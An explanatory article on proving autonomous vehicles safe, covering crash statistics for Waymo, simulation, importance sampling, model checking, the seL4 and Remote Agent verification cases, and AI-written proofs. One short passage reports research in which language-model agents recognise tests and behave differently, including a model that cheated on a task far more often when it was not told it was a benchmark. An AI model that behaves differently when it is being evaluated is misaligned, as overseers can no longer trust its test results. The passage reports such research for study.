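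Starting with 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would cut the shuttle's test from 34 years to about nine, which is still far too long to delay a launch. That initial confidence also needs support that no test of the shuttle could provide. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a simple safety subsystem without learned components, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify this by conventional means. The shuttle's pedestrian detector is learned, so it can't be verified that way.

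### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault.

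| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |

These miles are enough to support claims about injuries, including serious ones. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Even if Waymo's fleet averaged nine such crashes over that distance in the long run, a count of three or fewer would be unlikely, so luck cannot explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

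Biases in the comparison are a more serious worry than luck. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The airbag comparison still shows an 82% reduction, and neither problem affects it much. Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes there, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

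Another objection is that old cars and drunk drivers make the human average easy to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models driven by people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people typically report to the police. This reduction is smaller, but the crashes counted include many minor ones.

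There is now enough evidence to tell whether Waymo's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, as measured by injury crashes on the city streets where they operate. In January 2026, the journalist Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The Waymo comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Claims about safety on freeways or in snow would need separate evidence.

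### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo's total is less than 4 million miles short of the 275 million in the RAND report, and the company drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). However, the 275 million applies only if nobody dies, and at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by June 2026. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second death happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off and outside the five areas (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

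In the Tempe crash, a motorcycle struck the car from behind while it was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) says that another vehicle then hit the fallen rider and drove away. The statistics for human drivers also include deaths in cars that somebody else hit from behind. If analysts exclude a death like this one because the driverless car seems to have done nothing wrong, they would have to exclude such deaths for human drivers as well.

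A claim that a fleet could support with 275 million miles and no fatal crashes takes about 580 million miles if there are two. Waymo's record of two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 2.7. The US rate of 1.1 to 1.4 is well inside that interval, so the record is compatible with anything from a 90% reduction in deaths to a doubling. Even this comparison is rough, because the national figure is for deaths on all roads and the Waymo figure is for fatal crashes in a handful of cities. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

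All of these miles also come from deployment. Waymo describes the data as retrospective, separate from its safety review before each release. When its Atlanta service opened, an assessor would have had no driverless passenger miles there to analyse. After 8.6 million miles in the city, Waymo's cars had been in about seven injury crashes, clearly fewer than the 56 expected of human drivers. They had no crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about two expected of human drivers, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time. The fleet total also mixes many software releases, so somebody has to decide how relevant the older miles are to the current one.

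Developers can collect miles before release by putting a safety driver behind the wheel. But the driver will prevent many of the crashes the developers want to count, so they have to judge what the software would have done alone. Such tests can also endanger the public. In 2018, a self-driving test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

The shuttle's maker would face the same problem on a smaller scale. At the shuttle's speed, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 12 million hours, less than half of the 30 million needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour. In principle, a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week could demonstrate the target in a little over three years. But a university is unlikely to buy thousands of shuttles and run them on public streets for three years before it knows whether they are safe enough to release. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fleet would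 need more than 300 years.

### Using less severe crashes to predict deaths

Developers could count injuries instead of deaths. In the RAND figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so a fleet can measure its injury rate much sooner. If deaths fall in proportion to injuries, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes implies about 82% fewer deaths. There is good reason to expect at least somewhat fewer deaths, because Waymo designed its software to avoid speeding, impaired driving and distraction, which are among the leading causes of fatal crashes.

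The proportion depends on the driver, though. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one that causes a serious injury or death, whereas Waymo has had about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of the three that occurred. The difference favours Waymo here, but an assessor can't assume that the ratio of serious injuries to deaths will shift in the same direction.

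The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. The motorcyclist in Tempe died after a rear-end collision. Applying the overall reduction of 82% to such deaths would overstate the benefit, and the right figure for all deaths depends on how many come from each type of crash.

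The inference is least reliable for faults that human drivers don't have. Suppose the shuttle harmlessly bumps into something once every 10,000 hours, far less often than a human driver would. Suppose its detector also has a fault that makes the shuttle drive over a person lying in the road, which happens about once in a million hours. In a million hours, the engineers would expect around 100 bumps and one death. Judged by its bumps, the shuttle would seem to be an excellent driver, yet it would be missing its target by a factor of ten. Counting harmless bumps wouldn't reveal the fault, because the fault doesn't cause them.

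## Testing in simulation and by scenario

Engineers can accumulate test hours faster and more safely in simulation than on the road. A simulated shuttle can drive faster than real time, thousands of copies can drive at once, and nobody gets hurt when one hits a pedestrian. Ten thousand copies running at ten times real speed would cover the 30 million hours that the shuttle's target requires in under two weeks. If a failure forced the engineers to change the software and start again, they would lose another two weeks instead of another 34 years.

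The engineers would learn nothing from most of those hours, because the shuttle would just be circling a quiet campus. They can save more time by starting each run a few seconds before something happens. A scenario is a traffic situation, described with parameters, that engineers run as a test. For example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of the shuttle, and the parameters are her distance, her walking speed and the light. If somebody steps into the shuttle's path once every 10 hours, 30 million hours of driving contain 3 million such encounters. At 20 seconds each, they amount to about 17,000 hours of simulated driving.

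### From a scenario to a verdict

Engineers collect scenarios from crash reports, traffic recordings, their hazard analysis and logs of earlier test drives. They then decide which parameters to vary. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, cite a model that sorts parameters into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes and events, moving objects, environmental conditions such as weather, and digital information.

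*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) identifies three tools needed to run the tests: a simulator, a scenario generator and a monitor. The simulator advances in short steps. At each step, it gives every simulated road user information about its surroundings, collects their moves and computes the next situation. The generator steers the run towards the situation of interest, and the monitor checks the run against the specification. If the generator orders a simulated car to accelerate towards the shuttle, the order must be compatible with the way that car avoids collisions. Otherwise, the engineers are testing the shuttle against unrealistic driving.

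In one respect, judging the result is easier in simulation than on the street. The shuttle's braking requirement was hard to check because no formula can pick a pedestrian out of camera pixels. In a simulator, the engineers place the pedestrian in the scene, and the simulator stores her exact position. The monitor can therefore check whether a pedestrian is in the path even when the shuttle's detector misses her. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar check in a simulated warehouse, where a monitor tracked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator.

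But a monitor catches only the violations that somebody has defined. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomy systems over ten years, and *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues) analyses the bugs in nine of them. The team replayed logs of normal operation and altered values in the messages that pass between software components, for example by making a speed negative. Conventional robustness tests check only whether the software crashes, but the team also checked safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

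Only one of the mature systems, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only by checking the invariants. Testing only for crashes would have missed those 22, even though the software was violating its safety rules.

Some of the faults were elementary. The drone software ArduPilot limited the speed in each of two directions, but not the combined speed. With the same fault, the shuttle, whose limit is 10 m/s, could travel at 8 m/s north and 8 m/s east at once, a combined speed of 11.3 m/s, and still pass the check. The team also found that a robot built to assist people could hit itself with its own arm. The developers did not fix the bug, and the robot later hit itself in use, wrecking the tool at the end of the arm.

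### Counting the combinations

The engineers also need to know how much of the operating domain their runs have covered. For ordinary software, coverage can mean the share of the source code that tests execute. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and possible scenarios to measure against. Some researchers count how many of a neural network's internal units the tests activate. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider this limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, and they have the same reservation about tests based on a model's accuracy or the diversity of its inputs.

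Engineers can count combinations of parameter values instead. If the pedestrian scenario has 20 parameters and the engineers try five values of each, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. At a million runs a day, trying them all would take roughly 260,000 years, and a twenty-first parameter would multiply this by five.

Pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests. For any two parameters, every combination of their values must appear in at least one test. The shuttle scenario has 190 pairs of parameters with 25 value combinations each, or 4,750 in all. A single test includes 190 of these, so the engineers need at least 25 tests.

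Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of values for any two of the engineers' 20 parameters. For up to six parameters with five values each, there is a known table of 25 tests in which every such pair appears exactly once. The engineers split their 20 parameters into four groups of five. In the first 25 tests, they treat each group as a single parameter and give all its members the same value number, from one to five. This covers every pair of values for parameters in different groups. In the other 25, they apply the table inside all four groups at the same time, which covers the pairs within each group. At a million runs a day, all 50 tests take about four seconds.

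Pairwise tests will trigger a failure that needs only two conditions, such as low sun and dark clothing, if both are among the chosen values. They may miss a failure that also needs wet leaves. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests can cover at most 50 of them, so at least 60% go untested. For any four parameters, at least 92% go untested. The tests can also miss failures between the chosen values. If the engineers place the pedestrian at 15 m and 20 m, they won't find a detector fault that occurs only at 17 m.

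Sifakis and Harel suggest metamorphic testing as another way to reduce the number of tests. Engineers group scenarios that ought to satisfy the same properties and run one from each group. For example, they might treat a pedestrian who steps off the left kerb as equivalent to one who steps off the right. This is reasonable for the braking logic but risky for a trained detector, whose training data may include far more pedestrians on one side of the road than on the other.

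None of these counts gives a failure rate. If two of the 50 pairwise tests end in a collision, the shuttle might hit somebody every week or once in a thousand years, depending on how often those two combinations occur on the street.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling brings those frequencies back in. The engineers make dangerous situations much more common in the simulator than in reality, then give each crash less weight to compensate. Let x be everything that happens around the vehicle in one run. P(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated crash probability is

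(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight.

Suppose the pedestrian darts out from behind a parked van in one encounter in 10,000. The shuttle hits 1% of these pedestrians and no others, but the engineers don't know this yet. The true rate is one collision per million encounters, twice the limit they derived from the safety target. With realistic traffic, they would need about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions.

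Now the engineers make the pedestrian dart out in half of all runs. In 10,000 runs, this happens 5,000 times and causes about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, the same answer from 5,000 times fewer runs. With 50 collisions, the margin of error is about 28% either way at 95% confidence, so they can already tell that the shuttle misses its limit.

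Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. At each step of the simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in the shuttle's distance measurement, and learns from a score. The program gains a large bonus for causing a collision and loses points for improbable disturbances. If there is no collision, it loses more points the farther the shuttle was from the pedestrian, so even a failed attempt helps direct the search.

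The penalty for a disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability, so adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In base-10 logarithms, a collision that needs a 1-in-10,000 event and a 1-in-100 event has a total penalty of 6. A collision that needs three 1-in-1,000 events has a total penalty of 9, so the program ranks the first higher. Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance and had applied it to cars by 2018. Engineers can use the method to find which failure to fix next, but it doesn't combine all the possible failures into an overall failure rate.

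### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Importance sampling becomes harder in long runs with many vehicles. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for every move the surrounding traffic makes. If engineers change the probabilities of many of these moves, a few runs can get enormous weights and make the estimate unstable.

Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) got around this by distorting very few moves. Their simulated traffic normally follows patterns from real driving data. A neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, while the others drive as usual. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and rewarded it for traffic that gave a more precise crash estimate. Crashes were so rare that ordinary training made no progress in a related task, so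 the researchers discarded every time step with no crash in prospect, which was 99.78% of them in their basic highway experiment.

In that experiment, the car under test crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million runs of 400 m in natural traffic. Estimating this rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about three times per 1,000 runs. With the results weighted, 91,000 runs gave the same precision.

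| Test | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

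In the track tests, a real car running open-source driving software drove on physical roads and reacted to virtual traffic. The researchers also found that accelerated testing can make a car seem safer than it is. When they let the network generate its own training data while still learning, tests with the resulting traffic underestimated the car's crash rate.

With a speed-up of 2,100, the shuttle's 30 million hours would shrink to about 14,000, which 100 shuttles could drive in six days. But Feng and colleagues varied only the road geometry and the moving vehicles, two of the six layers. The shuttle's engineers would have to collect data on how often rain and low sun occur, and build these conditions into the simulator, before they could claim such a speed-up for them.

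### Generated worlds

Developers have since begun to supplement hand-built simulators with generative world models. These are neural networks, trained on recordings, that generate what a vehicle's sensors would pick up next if it took a given action. Nvidia released its Cosmos models in January 2025, and the British self-driving company Wayve introduced GAIA-2 that March. Waymo followed in February 2026 with a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. With such a model, the shuttle's engineers could test the camera detector on realistic images of a snowstorm or a loose horse without waiting to encounter either on campus.

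However, greater realism can make the monitor's job harder. Sifakis and Harel observed in 2022 that industrial simulators often run on game platforms, whose designers cared more about how a scene looks than about describing it precisely enough for a monitor to check. A world model can make this problem worse. If a pedestrian exists only as generated pixels, the simulator doesn't store her exact position, and the monitor has to detect her much as the shuttle does. Engineers can avoid this by supplying her position as an input, but then they have to verify that the model put her there.

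Other recent work is about finding dangerous cases. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a risk field, a measure of danger across the scene, to give reinforcement learning more frequent feedback than rare crashes provide. Zheng and colleagues propose using large general-purpose models to help generate scenarios and write tests, with independent tools checking the output wherever engineers can formally state what counts as correct. These checks seem wise, since a language model can easily generate a physically impossible scenario.

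### Errors that carry over from the simulator

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends on the assumed frequency of each situation. In the shuttle example, the engineers assumed that a pedestrian darts out in one encounter in 10,000. If this happens three times as often, the shuttle hits three people per million encounters, rather than the estimated one. Adding runs reduces the random error but not the error from the wrong frequency.

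A situation that nobody imagined has an assumed probability of zero, so it has no weight in the estimate and, like a missing requirement, causes no test to fail. For example, if every simulated pedestrian is upright, the estimate leaves out a detector fault that makes the shuttle drive over people lying in the road, and the shuttle could appear to meet its target. Importance sampling is unbiased only if the test can generate every situation in which a crash is possible, and engineers can't check this for situations they haven't thought of.

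The simulator can also get the outcome of a situation wrong. Sifakis and Harel point out that a model for checking traffic rules may leave out the weather, even though it affects how vehicles move. A simulated shuttle that always brakes as if the road were dry can stop in time for a pedestrian whom the real shuttle would hit on wet leaves.

OpenAI has measured how much such errors can distort a prediction, though for language models rather than vehicles. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions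 were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

Because the conversations came from real use, situations appeared at roughly the right frequencies. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as in the tools the model could use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

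Text conversations are easy to replay exactly, but a simulator can only approximate a street, so the shuttle's engineers have little reason to expect smaller errors. They would need a simulated failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to allow for a fivefold error, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to allow for a 21-fold error.

Despite these problems, Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only feasible way to validate a whole autonomous system, whether engineers design it from explicit models or train it from data. They argue that a complete system and its surroundings are too complex for more rigorous methods. But they reject the idea that a low risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, since "not all simulated miles are equally effective". Developers would have to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones, and importance weights do this only for situations in the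 model.

Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none. Engineers can check whether a simulated collision is real by trying to reproduce it on a test track. They have no comparable check on a billion runs without a failure, which are reassuring only if the simulator's assumptions hold.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods rely on software behaving the same way in a test as it does in service. AI agents built on language models can recognise a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice by its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another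 Anthropic model cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that all six models studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Assessors therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that a system will always behave worse once deployed.

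## Proving the decision and control software correct

Software can't pass a proof by recognising that it is being tested, because a proof covers every run its model allows. The shuttle's engineers can't yet write a proof for the whole vehicle, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But the planner and controller are ordinary code, written from rules. If the engineers assume the detector reports every pedestrian correctly, they can try to prove that this code always stops the shuttle in time.

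### Model checking

A model checker starts from a system's initial state and follows every possible next step from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If a state violates the specification, the checker prints the steps that led there.

Suppose the shuttle's detector sends one alert when a pedestrian appears. The planner checks for an alert and, if it finds none, goes to sleep until the next one arrives. The planner can be checking, about to sleep, asleep or braking, and the detector either has or hasn't sent its alert, which makes eight joint states. The model checker reaches seven of them, including one in which the planner is asleep even though the detector has already sent the alert. This happens if the detector sends the alert after the planner checks but before it goes to sleep. No other alert follows, so the shuttle never brakes.

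The gap between checking and sleeping might last a microsecond, so testers could drive for years without an alert arriving in it. The model checker finds the fault immediately because it tries every order in which the two components can act. The engineers can fix it by making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

### Deductive proof

Engineers can use algebra and logic to prove that the code has a property for all values at once. This method, called deductive proof, works better than listing states one by one for distances and speeds, which can take a huge number of values.

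Suppose somebody is standing in the shuttle's path at a distance of d metres, and the shuttle is travelling at v metres per second. It needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is 15 m at 10 m/s. The controller checks the distance 10 times a second and brakes if

d < 0.5v + v²/10 + 0.1v.

The engineers want to prove that d is at least the stopping distance at every check until the shuttle brakes. If this is true at one check and the controller doesn't brake, then d must be at least 0.5v + v²/10 + 0.1v. At constant speed, the shuttle covers 0.1v metres before the next check, which leaves at least the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/10. The property is therefore true at the next check and, by the same argument, at every later check until the shuttle brakes. A property that every step preserves is called an invariant.

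Attempting the proof can also expose mistakes. If a programmer leaves out the 0.1v, a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s doesn't brake when it is 15.5 m away. By the next check it is 14.5 m away and will overshoot by half a metre. The proof fails at the step that needs the missing term.

A real program has thousands of such steps, and its proof must also cover memory errors and numbers too large for the computer to store. Engineers therefore write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), which checks every step. Traditionally, people have to find the invariants and guide the proof.

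### Reachability analysis

The braking proof assumed a fixed reaction time and deceleration, but real brakes vary. Reachability analysis computes every position and speed a vehicle could have, given the range of each uncertain quantity. It applies to hybrid systems, which combine software that switches between modes, such as "cruise" and "brake", with physical quantities that change continuously.

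If the shuttle takes 0.3 to 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 to 6 m/s², it travels between 11.3 and 15 m before stopping. A formula is enough to calculate this range. For a vehicle that is also steering and correcting its course, a tool calculates how the whole set of possible positions and speeds changes over short time steps. At each step, it encloses the set in a simple shape, such as a box, and rounds outwards so that no possible position or speed is left out.

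Because of this rounding, the tool might report a range of 11 to 15.6 m. That proves the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian at 16 m, but the tool raises a false alarm for one at 15.3 m. The excess can also grow with every step until the box is too large to prove anything useful. Smaller boxes help but take more computing, since dividing each of six variables into 100 intervals produces a trillion boxes.

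Uncertainty about the surroundings widens the ranges further. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle that has to cope with currents and poor sonar data. Its developers used online reachability analysis, which runs during the mission, to account for this uncertainty.

### State explosion

The shuttle's alert example had eight joint states. Ten processes with 1,000 states each have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states. A computer that checks a billion states a second would need about 3 × 10¹³ years to check them all, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

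Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe driving planners that began as a state machine with fewer than five states. After developers patched them for awkward cases, the planners needed at least three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which they consider almost impossible to analyse or debug. Three machines with 20 states each can have up to 8,000 joint states, too many for a person to follow, but a model checker can explore them in well under a second. Checking becomes difficult when engineers add timers, messages and other road users to the model.

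Symbolic methods avoid listing states by describing whole sets of them with formulas. If the ten processes never interact, ten short conditions, one for each process, can describe all 10³⁰ states. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, a 1990 paper by Burch, Clarke and colleagues, applied this approach to very large state spaces. But when the processes do interact, the formula has to record which of their states can occur together, and it can grow exponentially too. The shuttle's software constantly multiplies speeds by times, and binary decision diagrams, a classic way to store such formulas, grow exponentially with the number of digits in the numbers being multiplied.

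Abstraction removes detail that the property doesn't depend on. For the braking rule at 10 m/s, the engineers could replace 1,000 possible distances with three ranges: under 15 m, 15 to 16 m, and over 16 m. If they could reduce each of the ten processes from 1,000 states to ten, they would have 10¹⁰ joint states, which the same computer could check in ten seconds.

A sound abstraction keeps every behaviour of the original and may add some impossible ones, so a proof also holds for the original, but an alarm may be false. Engineers remove false alarms by restoring detail, which increases the number of states again. An unsound abstraction can hide a real fault. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) warn in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* that simplifying the components of a driving system in this way can overlook critical behaviour.

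Partial-order reduction works because the order of independent steps doesn't matter. If ten processes each take one step, the steps can occur in 3.6 million orders, which together pass through 1,024 joint states. When no step affects another, a model checker needs to follow only one order, through 11 states. The method stops helping when the processes share data, because the order may then change the result. In the shuttle's alert example, the order of the steps caused the fault.

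### What no general tool can decide

Verifying hybrid systems also has a limit that more computing power cannot overcome. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues showed that no algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a given dangerous state. This reachability problem is decidable for systems with only clocks, but adding one variable that switches between two constant rates makes it undecidable. The resulting system can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt.

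Undecidability applies to the whole class of systems and doesn't prevent engineers from proving a particular one safe. The shuttle's braking proof, for example, took a few lines. But every general-purpose tool must fail on some systems, by running forever, giving up or raising a false alarm. Nobody can promise that a tool will give an answer for the next version of the shuttle.

A slightly easier question can be decidable. Gao, Kong and colleagues showed in 2014 that an algorithm can always determine whether a system is safe over a limited period of operation, if it may also report the system as unsafe when a tiny disturbance would make it so. Engineers would usually want to know about such a narrow margin anyway. The calculation can still take far too long, so computing time is usually the practical limit for a shuttle with many variables.

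### Remote Agent: the code that nobody modelled

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent became the first artificial intelligence software to control a spacecraft in operation. Two years earlier, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had applied the SPIN model checker to part of it. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what the team modelled and left out.

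The Remote Agent had three subsystems: a planner, a fault-diagnosis component, and an Executive that carried out the plans. The team modelled only some core services of the Executive, mainly the table of locks that prevents tasks from making conflicting demands, such as turning a camera on and off at the same time. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code by hand to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. This took 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about another week. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, taking 20 seconds or less.

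The team found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four arose because processes could interleave in ways the programmers hadn't expected. In one of these four, a monitoring process checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, missing an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The shuttle's planner had the same fault.

The Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but its Executive had stopped. Two of the Executive's processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This happened because one process had checked for an event, found none and gone to sleep just after the event arrived. More than 300 hours of system-level testing hadn't revealed this fault. The operators stopped the experiment and completed the remaining objectives that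 Friday.

The deadlock was in a part of the Executive that programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis ended. Nobody extended the model to cover it, because the Ames team's purpose was to evaluate the technique, not to approve the software for flight. After the failure, the Ames team tried to find the fault without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them without being told where the fault might be. Their model checker found the deadlock within a weekend.

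Model checking could therefore have found this fault before flight if somebody had applied it to the new code. But the 1997 work didn't prove even the modelled part correct, because the team had simplified the code informally and accepted that they might have removed errors. They later built a tool that could simplify programs soundly. In the deadlocked code, for example, each event had a counter that could grow without limit. The tool replaced it with yes-or-no variables, such as one recording whether the counter had changed since a process last read it.

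### seL4: a complete proof of a small program

The seL4 microkernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. If the shuttle ran its detector and braking software on the same computer, a kernel like this could prevent a crash in the detector from corrupting the braking software.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the code of an operating-system kernel, also called seL4, does only what its specification allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. The remaining C code starts the kernel.

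Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into the seL4 proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives 22 person-years, apparently counting both the writing and the proof. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take 6 person-years. They made seL4 easier to prove correct by running it on one processor, keeping interrupts mostly off, and moving device drivers outside the kernel.

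Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a second version had uncovered 16 before the team began verification in earnest.

The current list of assumptions, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries:

- Assembly code: the hand-written assembly, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- Hardware: the processor works as the model predicts and stays within its operating conditions.
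- Hardware management: the kernel handles caches and address translation correctly.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Virtual memory: the team correctly identified all the conditions that the kernel's own memory accesses must satisfy.
- Direct memory access: devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel.
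- Side channels: secrets don't leak through channels missing from the model, such as timing. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, largely removed this assumption by automatically comparing the compiled program with the C code. That took about two more person-years.

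The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that depends on assumptions about hardware. This is strong evidence that the proof works and that engineers should look for remaining faults in the code and hardware behavior that the proof assumes to be correct.

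Size is the main obstacle to proving autonomy software correct. Sifakis says the methods used on critical systems are limited to some hundreds of thousands of lines, and warns that costs can rise exponentially with size. If the shuttle's planner and controller had 100,000 lines, proving them correct would take about 126 person-years at seL4's rate. This estimate excludes work on the general tools and assumes that effort grows only in proportion to size.

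### AI systems that write proofs

AI has sharply reduced the effort these proofs take. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier AI provers that succeeded on roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted. Kan, Kan and Ertel gave whole theorems to Claude Code, a general programming agent, and let it retry up to 30 times using the proof assistant's error messages. It proved all 4,257 theorems they chose from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. It also proved all 217 theorems about parts of Rust's standard library.

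The human proofs of Iris are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The agent also started from theorems that people had formulated and arranged in a workable order. Agents do worse on less well-prepared tasks. *Vero* (2026) tests them on 43 software projects, each with several modules and specifications that people had prepared. The best agent fully solved 27 projects (63%) but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones.

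Success also depends on the model and the number of attempts. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models with one attempt at each theorem. The best proved 12% of the theorems, and three proved none. Many attempts failed because the model made syntax errors or ran out of space. An agent with error messages and 29 more attempts could often fix these failures.

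The strongest result so far is for a whole operating-system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small kernel that its developers had not designed for proof, and found 11 bugs in it.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
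| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Processors | One | Eight, running at the same time |
| Compiler and boot code | Assumed correct | Covered by the proof |
| Guarantee that every request finishes | Yes | No |

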